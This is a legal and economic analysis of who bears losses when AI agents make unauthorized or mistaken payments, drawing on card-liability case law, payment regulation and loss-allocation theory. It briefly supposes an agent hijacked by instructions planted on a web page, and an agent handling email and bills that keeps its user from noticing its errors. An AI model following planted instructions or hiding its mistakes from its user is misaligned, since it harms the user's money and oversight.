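In *Towers World Airways Inc. v. PHH Aviation Systems Inc.* (1991), Towers had leased a corporate jet and had a credit card for its fuel. It let the chief pilot, Fred Jay Schley, use the card for flights carrying Towers executives. Schley also charged about $89,000 of fuel for charter flights carrying other customers, though another company had agreed to pay for that fuel. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, ruled that Towers owed the full amount.

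The court relied on what the fuel sellers could see. Pilots customarily carried fuel cards, this card bore the jet's registration number, and Schley had already used it to buy fuel for the same jet with Towers' approval. The disputed purchases differed from the permitted ones only in who was aboard the jet. The court did not decide that lending a card for one purpose always creates apparent authority to use it for others.

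An airline that sells a ticket to an AI agent through an ordinary browser is in much the same position as the fuel sellers, but one that receives a signed mandate with a $400 limit can see that limit. Still, the Second Circuit doubted that a cardholder could escape liability by telling a merchant about a limit, because merchants usually assume that anyone entrusted with a card may use it freely. That assumption was reasonable for a plastic card, but it is hard to defend when the limit arrives with the order.

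### Telling the bank to stop

Two women in Utah, each separated from her husband, wrote to Walker Bank to try to end their liability for their husbands' card charges. Betty Jones told the bank in November 1977 that she would no longer pay for her husband's charges on two accounts. The bank revoked the accounts and asked for the cards back, but the couple kept using them until Jones gave hers up the following March. By then the balance was $2,685.70. Gloria Harlan had a similar dispute with the bank.

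In *Walker Bank & Trust Co. v. Jones* (1983), the Supreme Court of Utah held both women liable for their husbands' charges by three votes to two. The husbands' cards carried their own names and signatures, so merchants could reasonably believe that the husbands had permission to use them. In the majority's view, a letter to the bank did not change what the merchants saw, and the women could have protected themselves by returning all the cards.

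Justice Durham, dissenting, asked who could have prevented the loss. Once the bank had the letter, it could refuse the charges, move the account to a new number and list the old cards in the warning bulletins that merchants received. A wife could not easily recover a card from an estranged husband and might not know where he was. Durham also cited a 1980 order in which the FTC told Shell Oil to stop charging cardholders for purchases that a former authorised user made after the cardholder had given notice.

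Courts remained divided on whether a cardholder's notice to the issuer limited another user's apparent authority. In 1991, the Second Circuit agreed with the Utah majority that it did not, because it was "totally unrealistic" to expect an issuer to pass a cardholder's restrictions on to numerous merchants. The Louisiana court had decided that notice did end the authority.

The official comment on Regulation Z now supports Durham's result. Under the comment, a cardholder who lent someone a card is not liable for purchases that person makes after the cardholder tells the issuer to stop allowing them. The practical objection is also weaker now, because an issuer can disable a token that only one AI agent uses without cancelling the user's card or contacting any merchant. If the user has set a $400 cap, the issuer can also refuse any payment above it. A court that applied the 1991 reasoning to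 such a token would be relying on a difficulty that no longer exists.

### Statements that nobody read

Edward Minskoff checked the American Express bills of his New York real estate firm himself until 1991, when the firm hired Susan Schrader Blumenfeld as office manager. Blumenfeld, who screened the post, obtained two extra cards by fraud, charged more than $300,000 to them and paid the bills with forged cheques. American Express sent at least 28 statements naming her as a cardholder before the firm's bank asked about an unusually large cheque in November 1993.

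Minskoff and the firm sued to recover $276,334.06. In *Minskoff v. American Express Travel Related Services Company Inc* (1996), the Second Circuit divided the loss by date. American Express had to bear the charges on each card until the firm had received the first statement showing fraud and had a reasonable time to read it. The firm had to bear later charges because its failure to read the statements had created apparent authority.

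That division follows each side's ability to prevent the loss. American Express could have checked the card applications, while only the firm could recognise a false charge on a bill. The ruling also limits credit card users' usual protection against theft. In the earlier example, the bank sent a statement at the end of June showing the thief's first purchases, and the thief spent the last $1,200 in September. If the thief had used a stolen credit card number, an issuer could cite the 1996 ruling to hold a user who never read the June statement liable for the $1,200. The user would reply that a stranger with a stolen number looks much less like an authorised user than an office manager with a card in her own name.

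Judge Rogers, writing for the D.C. Circuit in 2004, rejected part of this reasoning in a similar dispute between American Express and an architecture firm. The court held that repeatedly paying a bill in full created apparent authority, because the payments gave the issuer reason to think nothing was wrong, but that merely failing to read the bill did not. Users who pay their card bills automatically could therefore lose protection without ever looking at a statement.

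The risk is greater when the user lets an AI agent manage both email and payments. Minskoff's firm relied on Blumenfeld to handle the bills that would have exposed her. An agent that sorts receipts and pays bills could likewise keep the user from noticing its mistakes, even without intending to hide them.

### Delegates who knew the limit

Most of these cases concern people who knew, or almost certainly knew, that they were spending without permission. According to Martin, McBride had been told about the $500, and Blumenfeld forged cheques. Schley is a partial exception, because he testified that Towers had allowed the charter purchases and the court never decided whether that was true.

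An AI agent that buys a $900 ticket may have misread a price or lost track of an instruction, without anyone deciding to break the limit. The card cases therefore cannot show how a court would divide the loss from such a mistake. Whether the overspending was deliberate may not matter for apparent authority, but it does for actual authority. A person who reasonably misreads an ambiguous request can still have actual authority, and the cardholder then has no claim that the payment was unauthorised. If courts applied that standard to software, users who give vague instructions would lose these disputes more often.

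A cardholder can also pursue a dishonest delegate. Blumenfeld agreed to repay $250,000 in return for a promise not to sue. Holding a cardholder liable to the bank is less harsh when the cardholder chose the delegate and can recover some of the money from that person. A user whose agent overspends has a claim only against the agent provider, on terms the provider wrote.

### The customer's word against the machine's record

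Case D, in which a user denies ordering a $380 ticket, resembles *Judd v. Citibank* (1980), a dispute from the early years of cash machines. Judd, a customer in New York, denied making withdrawals totalling $800. She had been at work at the times recorded for the withdrawals, and a letter from her employer supported her. Citibank produced computer printouts and argued that nobody could have withdrawn the money without the card and the secret code.

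The court believed Judd and awarded her the $800. It refused to treat a machine's record as conclusive against a credible witness, especially when Citibank's own witness had described malfunctions in the system. The same reasoning would let a court believe an AI agent's user over a log showing a valid token. But Judd's alibi was persuasive because she could not have been at work and at a cash machine at the same time. An AI agent can buy a ticket while its user is at work, so the user in case D would need other evidence, such as a record of the conversation that shows no request for a flight.

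*Ognibene v. Citibank* (1981) was about furnishing, which means voluntarily handing over the means of access to an account and removes Regulation E's protection. A swindler watched Ognibene enter his code and make a withdrawal, then pretended to report a fault on the customer service phone between two cash machines. He persuaded Ognibene to lend him his card to test the other machine, and took $400.

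The court made Citibank refund the money. A thief needed both the card and the code to withdraw cash, and Ognibene had handed over only the card. The bank also knew about this trick and had not adequately warned him.

Ognibene helps the user in case B, who gave credentials to the agent provider but nothing to the outsider who planted instructions on a web page. It helps less in case A, where the user deliberately gave the agent everything it needed to pay. A user who had shared only a login to track spending could also cite Ognibene, if the agent needed a separate code to pay and took it from the user's email without permission.

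More recent disputes over payment apps and online banking have depended on who sent the money. In *Wilkins v. Navy Federal Credit Union* (2023), a swindler had persuaded a customer to send money through Zelle. A federal court in New Jersey dismissed the customer's claim because the customer had initiated the transfers, so they were not unauthorised. In *New York v. Citibank* (2025), the state's attorney general sued the bank after swindlers obtained customers' login details and sent wires themselves. A federal judge in Manhattan let part of the case proceed. The judge read the Electronic Fund Transfer Act's exclusion for wires as covering the transfer between banks, but not the customer's electronic order to the bank. Citibank appealed.

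A payment by a hijacked agent falls between these two cases, because the outsider never logs in to the account and the user never decides to pay. A bank would compare the payment to *Wilkins*, as the order came through a tool the user had chosen. But the user has the stronger argument, since the customer in *Wilkins* meant to send the money.

### When a representative gives the bank an order

The UK Supreme Court decided *Philipp v Barclays Bank* in 2023. Fraudsters had persuaded Fiona Philipp, a Barclays customer, to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. She gave the payment orders in person, but argued that Barclays should have refused them because the circumstances were suspicious.

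The court rejected this argument because a bank must normally carry out a customer's clear order promptly, even an unwise one. The court allowed only a narrower claim to continue, that Barclays had been too slow in trying to recover the money.

The court's reasoning about representatives matters more for AI agents. Earlier judgments had sometimes held banks liable for paying on the orders of a dishonest company director. The Supreme Court said those cases depended on authority. A director has no actual authority to defraud the company. The bank can usually rely on the director's apparent authority, but not if the circumstances would make a reasonable bank suspect fraud and it asks no questions. The bank then pays without authority and cannot charge the payment to the company's account.

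Suppose an AI agent with access to a British account sends money to a stranger because of planted instructions. If a court treated the agent like a human representative, the bank could lose its defence of apparent authority by ignoring clear warning signs. In the £900 version of case A, a single payment to a well-known airline would give the bank no reason for suspicion unless the user had told it about a £400 limit. If the court instead treated the agent as the user's tool, the agent's order would be the user's own, as in Philipp's case, and the bank would have to carry it out.

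In *UA v Eurobank Bulgaria* (2024), the EU Court of Justice considered payments that a bank had made from a customer's money on the orders of someone who presented a power of attorney, a document that lets one person act for another. The customer disputed the document and said the payments were unauthorised. The case arose under the first Payment Services Directive, which PSD2 replaced.

In the directive, a "payment instrument" is the means by which a customer orders a payment. The court held that a procedure the customer and the bank have agreed on for accepting orders from the holder of a power of attorney can be a payment instrument, but the power of attorney in itself is not.

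A signed mandate for an AI agent resembles a power of attorney, because it records what the user allowed. By the same reasoning, a mandate agreed only between a user and an agent provider would not automatically become a payment instrument for the user's bank. It probably would become one if the user and the bank had agreed how the bank would check mandates. Banks that want to rely on mandates therefore have a reason to cover them in their account agreements.

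### Contracts that no person reviewed

American law has long allowed two programs to make a binding contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts without a person's review. Under section 14, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, which applies only if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

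The official comments on UETA treat such a program as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. In case A, the airline could cite them to argue that the $900 contract binds the user, even though nobody approved the fare. E-SIGN leaves more room for dispute because it does not specify when a program's action is attributable to a particular person. Neither law determines whether the user consented to the *payment* under Regulation E or Regulation Z.

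Section 10 of UETA also lets an individual cancel a transaction after making an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent, if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. For example, a shopper might type 11 instead of 1 on a website with no confirmation page. To cancel, the shopper must report the error promptly, return the goods as instructed and not have benefited from them.

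This rule fits case A badly. The user's agent, not the user, made the error in dealing with the airline's website, and the website probably displayed the price and asked for confirmation before it took the order. The user could argue that the relevant dealing was the instruction to the agent provider's software, but that would not obviously cancel a contract with the airline.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a serious pricing mistake in trades between programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off the market prices that its system needed. B2C2's program then sold 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, about 250 times the market rate, using a fallback price that its programmer had set for emergencies. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

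Quoine argued that the buyers had made a fundamental mistake about the price, which can cancel a contract if the other side knew about it. A program does not know anything, so the majority examined what the programmer knew or believed from the writing of the software until the trades. The programmer had not intended to exploit a mistake, and B2C2 won. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked whether an honest and reasonable trader who learned of the price would have realised at once that something was wrong.

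The majority's approach suited B2C2's program, which always gave the same output for the same input. A developer of an AI model cannot foresee its choices in the same way, so the developer's beliefs may reveal very little about a particular purchase. Lord Mance's approach would be easier to apply, but it would not help in case A, since $900 is an ordinary price for a flight. It would help if an agent paid $9,000 for the same seat and the airline's staff noticed.

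Companies have had less success blaming their own software. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot wrote that passengers could claim the reduction after travelling. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including its chatbot. It rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, or about C$812 with interest and fees.

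The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would help a user with a claim against an agent provider. Suppose the agent in case A tells its user, "This fare is refundable and costs $380", and then pays $900 for a non-refundable one. Like Air Canada, the provider chose to let its software make statements to customers. The provider's position is stronger if the agent chose badly but made no statement. Unlike a bank refund, a successful claim would put the loss on the company that could have tested and corrected the software. The provider's terms might still limit what the user could recover. *Agentic AI*, an analysis by the British law firm Bristows, warns that customers may have very little recourse against AI suppliers under their contracts.

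### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most important court ruling on a shopping agent so far concerns access to a website. The AI company Perplexity offers a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop on Amazon through a user's account. Amazon sued in November 2025 because the assistant did not identify itself and Perplexity would not keep it off the site.

In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to stop the purchases while the case continued (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots*, 2026). The judge thought Amazon would probably win because it had not permitted the access, even if its customers had (law firm Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026).

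The Ninth Circuit lifted the order on 4 August. Amazon had relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which punishes anyone who "accesses" a computer without permission. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the assistant sends screenshots from the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. Only the browser on the user's machine contacts Amazon, so the court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed the site. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026).

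Banks will probably cite those words to argue that the user, and not another "person", bought the $900 ticket.

The ruling supports that argument less than it first appears to. The court limited it to "access" under the anti-hacking laws and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for the assistant's actions. It also read a criminal statute narrowly, partly because a broader reading might have exposed ordinary users to prosecution. In a payment dispute, treating the user as the actor would instead harm the user, and courts generally interpret consumer protection statutes in the consumer's favour.

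The result also depended on the product's design. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) says that a system whose own servers contact a website might be treated differently, and many agents work that way. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman expects courts to examine how much a provider helps its users. He sees an undefined line beyond which the provider becomes the legally relevant actor. For payments, the location of the browser seems a poor test of who should bear the $900 loss, because the provider's model chooses the ticket whether the browser runs on a laptop or in a data centre.

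Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

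The Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that Amazon's terms on agents are addressed to its customers, not to companies such as Perplexity. A user who sends an agent to a shop that forbids agents may therefore be breaking a contract with the shop. The breach would not determine whether the payment was authorised, but the shop could raise it if the user asks for a refund.

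Amazon also began blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, on 20 September. According to Constantin, Amazon said Muse appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that the assistant "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because it uses them from secure storage. This design reduces the risk of theft, but it may not change who bears the loss from a mistake. A user who puts a card into storage that Meta controls, so that Muse can spend with it, has arguably furnished the card to Meta even if the model never receives the number.

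### Refunds for children's purchases

In the cases above, courts mostly asked whether the customer had given someone permission to pay. When children ran up bills in games on their parents' phones and tablets, the FTC instead asked whether the companies that ran the app stores had obtained the account holder's consent to each charge.

After a parent typed a password to approve one purchase on an Apple device, a child could buy more without the password for 15 minutes. The FTC alleged that Apple had not explained this to parents. One parent reported that a daughter had spent $2,600 in a single game. Google's store at first required no password for purchases inside apps, and later required one but then allowed more purchases without it for 30 minutes. Amazon's store also required no password for these purchases at first.

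| Company | How the case ended | Refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Settlement, January 2014 | At least $32.5 million |
| Google | Settlement, September 2014 | At least $19 million |
| Amazon | A federal judge found it liable in April 2016, and both sides dropped their appeals in April 2017 | More than $70 million in charges eligible |

The FTC relied on the FTC Act's ban on unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. Apple and Google had to obtain express, informed consent before charging for in-app purchases.

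Under payment law, the parents might have recovered nothing. A bank could have argued that a parent who typed in a password and handed over the tablet had furnished the means to pay, much as Martin had when he gave McBride his card. The FTC instead placed the loss on the companies, which could easily have prevented it by asking for the password again. They had also profited from the unwanted purchases by keeping a share of each sale, typically 30%.

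Connecting a card to an AI agent can work like Apple's 15-minute period, except that it may last for months. If a provider's setup screen leads users to expect that the agent will ask before each purchase, and the agent spends without asking, the FTC could make nearly the same argument it made against Apple. The argument would be strongest against a provider that charges the card itself. A provider whose agent only fills in an airline's checkout page could reply that the airline charged the card, though the FTC could still challenge what the provider led users to expect. The argument is much weaker if the provider clearly explained the risk and offered a spending cap that the user declined, because the user could then have avoided the loss.

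The FTC would also find it harder to win refunds today. In the Amazon case it went straight to court under section 13(b) of the FTC Act. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that this section does not allow courts to order repayment. The agency would now usually have to complete its own administrative case against an agent provider before asking a court to order refunds for users, unless the provider agreed to settle or had broken an FTC rule or another statute that allows refunds.

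## Economic theory of who should bear payment losses

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that losses should generally fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent them at the lowest cost. A company that has to pay for mistakes will spend money to prevent them as long as prevention costs less than paying. If the loss falls on someone who can't prevent it, the mistakes continue. Apple, for example, could have prevented most of the unwanted purchases by children by asking for the password again.

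Courts rarely know what each precaution costs. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, proposed an easier test, in which the court asks which party is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on that comparison. For the $900 ticket, that party is probably the agent provider, which can count how often its agent exceeds a price limit and change the software for everyone. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would similarly apply strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, when a financial AI system fails to carry out a task properly.

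*Cybersecurity in the Payment Card Industry* calls it "highly unlikely" that any one person or institution is the cheapest cost avoider for card payments, because preventing losses takes coordinated work along the whole chain. This objection is somewhat persuasive when an agent is hijacked, since both the provider and the bank can help to stop it, but much less so when an agent ignores a stated price limit.

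### When both sides can take care

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, points out that Calabresi's idea assumes either party could prevent the accident alone. In Shavell's own model, the probability of an accident, p(x, y), depends on both the injurer's spending on care, x, and the victim's, y. If an accident causes harm h, the best outcome minimises the total cost, x + y + p(x, y)h.

If the injurer always pays for the full harm, the injurer has the right incentive to prevent it, but the victim takes no care. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. A user who is certain of a refund has little reason to word a request carefully or set a spending cap.

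Making the injurer pay unless the victim was careless can give both sides a reason to take care. The gross negligence rule in EU and UK payment law loosely resembles this. Another rule makes the injurer pay only if the injurer was careless. In theory, both sides take proper care under that rule too, but an agent provider that took proper care would owe nothing for the mistakes its agent still made. The provider could leave the losses from those mistakes out of its prices, and people would use the agent too much.

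Both rules require someone to decide what counted as proper care. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more to run for every dollar victims receive. An inquiry into whether a user worded a $200 request carelessly could easily cost more than $200.

### Three principles for consumer payments

In *A Theory of Loss Allocation for Consumer Payments* (1987), Robert Cooter and Edward Rubin used three economic principles to analyse whether a bank or its customer should bear a loss. Loss spreading is a reason to place the loss on the party that can divide it among many people. A bank with a million customers can recover $900 by charging each of them about a tenth of a cent, while the same loss could leave one household unable to pay its rent. Loss reduction is a reason to place the loss on the party that can prevent such losses at the lowest cost. Loss imposition concerns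 the cost of applying the rule, and is a reason to prefer simple rules to arguments about fault.

Facciolo (2008), in *Unauthorized Payment Transactions and Who Should Bear the Losses*, quotes their conclusion that the bank should be strictly liable for a loss only it can reduce. If the consumer can also take precautions, they conclude that a fixed rule should divide the loss, with a fairly low limit on the consumer's share. The $50 limits in US law work much like this.

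Cooter and Rubin considered how to divide losses between a consumer and a financial institution. An AI agent adds a third party, the company that provides the agent. The bank can still spread the loss, and users can easily claim from it because they already have an account there. But the agent provider can often prevent the loss more cheaply. One solution is for the bank to refund the user and then recover the money from the provider, as EU law already allows when the provider is a licensed payment initiation service.

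*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's work to AI agents. If several parties can each reduce the harm, any party that bears none of the loss will spend too little on prevention. Under current rules, the person who approves an agent's last step may bear a loss while the designer of the memory component that caused the error bears none.

### What each party does when it bears the loss

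In an illustrative example, an AI agent makes payments of $200, and 1% of them go wrong, losing the full $200 each time. The agent provider could ask users to confirm each purchase, or the bank could monitor the payments.

| Precaution | Cost per payment | Payments that go wrong | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1% | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Confirmation step by the agent provider | $0.30 | 0.2% | $0.40 | $0.70 |
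| Monitoring by the bank | $0.50 | 0.7% | $1.40 | $1.90 |

The confirmation step alone is the best choice. If the bank also monitored the payments and caught the same proportion of the remaining errors, it would spend $0.50 to save $0.12. The bank earns $0.50 on each payment before paying for monitoring or losses.

**The user bears the loss.** The provider saves $0.30 by leaving out the confirmation step, and the bank has no reason to monitor. The user loses an average of $2.00 per payment. Users should be willing to pay $0.30 more for an agent that saves them $1.60, so a provider could try to sell a safer one. But Levitin (2015) observes that consumers choose a payment product with many features rather than buying security separately. Few shoppers would notice the difference between error rates of 1% and 0.2%.

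If the bank bears the loss, it loses an average of $1.50 per payment without monitoring and $1.40 with monitoring, so it does best by refusing the agent. It can profit from an unmonitored agent only if fewer than one payment in 400 goes wrong. The confirmation step would reduce errors to one in 500 and let the bank earn $0.10 per payment, but only the provider can add that step.

**The agent provider bears the loss.** Each payment would cost the provider $2.00 without the confirmation step and $0.70 with it, so the provider adds the step. The bank keeps its $0.50. The provider has to earn at least $0.70 a payment from users or merchants to cover its costs, so the agent's price reflects the cost of the agent's mistakes.

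The $0.30 does not include the user's annoyance. The confirmation step saves $1.30 overall, so a user who would pay more than $1.30 to avoid an interruption is better off without the step.

When a bank refuses an agent, users also lose whatever time or money the agent would have saved them. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) model a similar conflict between a user, an agent provider and an online platform. If the platform can block agents at will, users and providers invest too little in making the agents work. If users have an unconditional right to use agents, providers invest too little in safety because other people bear some of the harm. Zhang and Xu favour certification, under which the platform must admit agents that meet a verifiable standard and may block the rest.

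In the payment example, a bank that bears the loss would earn $0.10 a payment by accepting an agent with a certified confirmation step, so it would do so voluntarily. A legal duty to accept certified agents would matter more if the bank wanted to protect its own shopping agent from competition.

### When the agent becomes more accurate

The best rule may change as AI improves. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) models a developer that decides how much to spend on accuracy and an operator that decides whether to check the AI's advice before acting on it. If the developer is liable for harm, it has a reason to improve the AI, but the operator has less reason to check. Making the operator liable is worthwhile only if it leads to checking. Once the AI is accurate enough, checking is unnecessary and the developer should be liable.

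If the agent's error rate without confirmation fell from 1% to 0.1%, the expected loss would be $0.20, and a $0.30 confirmation step would cost more than it could save. De Chiara and colleagues also warn that a better AI can lead people to stop checking while checks are still worthwhile. Their model concerns harm to outsiders when a person acts on an AI's advice, so it applies better to a user who approves each purchase than to one whose agent pays unattended.

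### False claims and unread confirmations

Some users will claim refunds for purchases they did order, like the user in case D who denied ordering a $380 ticket. Suppose the bank or provider must refund every complaint in full, and users falsely dispute 0.5% of the $200 payments. These false claims add $1.00 to the average cost of a payment. A provider that bears the loss still adds the confirmation step, but it now needs to earn $1.70 per payment. Honest users pay for the false claims through higher prices.

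A bank that bears the loss can tolerate fewer false claims. With the confirmation step in place, it earns only $0.10 a payment, so one false claim in every 2,000 payments uses up its profit. At a false-claim rate of 0.5%, the bank does best by refusing even a careful agent.

Now suppose the provider can keep a reliable record of what each user requested, for $0.05 a payment, and can use it to defeat 95% of false claims. The table covers the case where the provider has added the confirmation step and pays for it.

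| Situation | Provider's cost per payment if it bears the loss | Bank's profit per payment if it bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| No false claims | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| False claims, no record | $1.70 | −$0.90 |
| False claims, reliable record | $0.80 | $0.05 |

The record makes full refunds affordable again. It would probably help more than the table shows, because fewer people would make false claims if they expected to lose. But when the bank bears the loss, the provider pays for the record and the bank gets most of the savings, so the bank has to insist on one.

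Whoever designs the transaction record can also influence who wins a dispute. Chan (2026), in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, shows that the available record limits which liability rules can work, and that developers can design it with future disputes in mind. For example, an agent provider might record that the user tapped "confirm" but not that the screen wrongly described the ticket as refundable. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that payment protocols sign the transaction, not the decision that led to it, so a signature could prove that the agent paid $900 without showing why it exceeded a $400 limit.

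Full refunds can also make honest users careless. The confirmation step prevents errors only if users read it. Suppose reading takes $0.10 worth of a user's time. A user who will get all the money back gains nothing by reading, so they tap "confirm" without reading. If every user did this, the provider would pay $0.30 for a step that prevented no errors, and would drop it.

Making the user bear a small share of the loss is enough to change this. Reading reduces the chance of an error by 0.8 percentage points, so it is worth more than $0.10 to a user who would bear more than $12.50 of each $200 loss. A $50 share would be more than enough. Making the user bear the full $200 would remove the provider's reason to offer the step. This supports Cooter and Rubin's low limit on the consumer's share of the loss.

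The user's share does not have to be money. Facciolo quotes Ronald Mann, a scholar of payments law, who suggested in 2005 that the hassle of reversing a charge may be enough to keep consumers careful. If disputing a payment takes an hour that the user values at $20, the user has a reason to read the confirmation even when the refund is certain.

### When contracts can correct a badly placed loss

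The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if people can bargain easily, they will often reach an efficient result whoever the law holds responsible for a loss. Suppose the law makes the bank pay for the agent's mistakes. The bank can refuse to accept the agent unless the provider adds the confirmation step. A provider that earns more than $0.30 a payment will agree, because otherwise it earns nothing from that bank's customers. If the provider earns only $0.25, the bank can contribute $0.07 and both still make money.

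In each case, the provider adds the step, just as it would if the law made it bear the loss. The legal rule then affects how the bank and provider divide the profit, but not how many payments go wrong.

Card networks can arrange such bargains on a large scale. If 4,000 banks each needed a contract with each of 50 agent providers, they would need 200,000 contracts, while one network rule can bind them all. A network can also use fees to compensate whoever bears a loss. Truth on the Market's *Allocating the Costs of Fraud* (2009) calls interchange, the fee that issuers receive on card purchases, an essential lever for reallocating fraud costs. If an issuer had to pay for both the confirmation step and the remaining losses, an extra $0.20 of interchange would let it break even.

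*Cybersecurity in the Payment Card Industry* generally opposes government intervention but makes an exception for fraud. Even so, it argues that no public body outside the card system is likely to design a better strategy for preventing losses than private parties can. Levitin (2011) disagrees in *Private Disordering*, arguing that card payments involve too many participants for real bargaining, so the rules reflect the market power of the strongest party. The loss often falls on whoever is least likely to stop using the system when its cost rises, such as a shop that can't afford to refuse Visa cards, even if that party can do little about fraud.

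As evidence, Levitin notes that almost identical payment systems have different liability rules and security standards in different countries, which suggests that some of these rules and standards are inefficient. We can't tell from the comparison which ones are, and countries may have different fraud problems. Still, Levitin's theory is a more convincing explanation of why an airline might have to pay for an agent's $900 mistake than the idea that all the parties agreed to it.

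A network that avoids liability may be acting efficiently. *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?* (Zennyo, 2023) models an online marketplace where the platform accepts no liability because sharing it would lead sellers to spend less on safety. In the model, forcing the platform to share liability can help or hurt consumers. By the same logic, a network that paid for every agent's mistakes could make providers less careful, unless it also removed bad agents.

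A contract between a bank and an agent provider also has to account for the user's instructions to the agent, which the bank can't see. If the provider owes money only for its agent's errors, it can blame the user's wording in every dispute. The contract could instead make the provider repay every disputed payment, but then the bank would have little reason to reject false claims. Card issuers already have this problem when they can recover refunds from merchants. If an agent types a stored card number into a shop's checkout page, the bank may not know that it needs a contract with anyone.

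### Agent providers that cannot pay

Making the provider liable works only if it can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that a company with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because it can't lose more than it has. It therefore takes too many risks and may spend too little on safety.

Most of an agent's mistakes are small and occur at a steady rate, so even a modest company can pay for them. The greater danger is thousands of copies of the same agent failing together. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that an attacker hijacks an agent and makes 50,000 payments of $200, a loss of $10 million. A defence that removes this risk for $100,000 a year is worth buying, because it prevents an expected loss of $200,000 a year. But a provider with only $1 million can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $20,000 a year and it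 saves money by leaving the agent undefended.

The bank's contract can't fix this by promising full repayment, because the provider will not have the money. Shavell considers several remedies:

- **Compulsory insurance.** Insurance makes the provider pay for expected losses through its premiums. An insurer could easily check whether an agent has a confirmation step and charge less if it does. It would have more trouble judging how carefully staff test each update. If premiums do not depend on such care, the provider has even less reason to take it.
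- **Minimum assets.** The law could require a provider to have, say, $10 million before its agent may spend users' money. This would also exclude a start-up that could afford the expected losses but not the worst possible one. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that both financial requirements can keep out companies with few assets.
- **Liability for a connected company.** A court or statute could hold another company liable if it has money and can influence the provider. A bank or card network that decides which agents to admit is an obvious candidate.
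- **Safety regulation.** A regulator could require the defence directly, if it knows which defences work.

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2025) makes the case for holding a connected company liable. Platform liability is unnecessary if the companies on the platform can pay for all the harm they cause. If they can't, making the platform liable for the unpaid part gives it a reason to charge more and to detect and block harmful companies. In the hijacking example, a network would owe the $9 million that the provider could not pay, so it would require the $100,000 defence. The network might also exclude small providers whose safety it could not judge cheaply.

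Kolt raises a different problem, which is that well-resourced developers might avoid building specialised agents if the law held those agents to a higher standard than general-purpose ones. A company could then offer payments through a general assistant instead of a carefully designed shopping agent.

### How much of the loss to leave with the user

Users are the only people in the payment chain who know what they wanted, so they can set limits beforehand and recognise a bad purchase afterwards. Kolt cites the legal scholar Miriam Buiten, who argues that developers and users should share liability because neither fully controls an autonomous system. If users bear some of the loss, they also have a reason to avoid agents that often make mistakes.

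Prompt reporting is especially valuable when an agent repeats an error. Facciolo describes a man who went through his late mother's bank account and found a $75 monthly charge from a pornography website. The charge had continued for five years and totaled about $4,500, and neither parent had noticed it. A complaint after the first statement would have prevented nearly all of the loss. But the risk of losing the money had not led the couple to check their statements, so making consumers bear the loss does not guarantee that they will take care.

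Users often cannot judge how safe an agent is before they choose it. Lawfare argues that users' responsibility should grow with their capacity to make informed decisions about using AI. By that standard, a user who declined a clear offer of a spending cap should bear more of the loss than one whose provider offered no cap and published no error rate. Users cannot guard against a theft from the provider's servers, so charging them even $50 would do nothing to prevent it.

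Dividing losses this precisely costs money, because someone would have to establish what the provider offered and what the user saw. Arguing over a $50 share could cost more than $50. A fixed share that applies only to purchases the user confirmed would be cheaper to administer, but it would sometimes charge a user who read the screen carefully and still missed the error.

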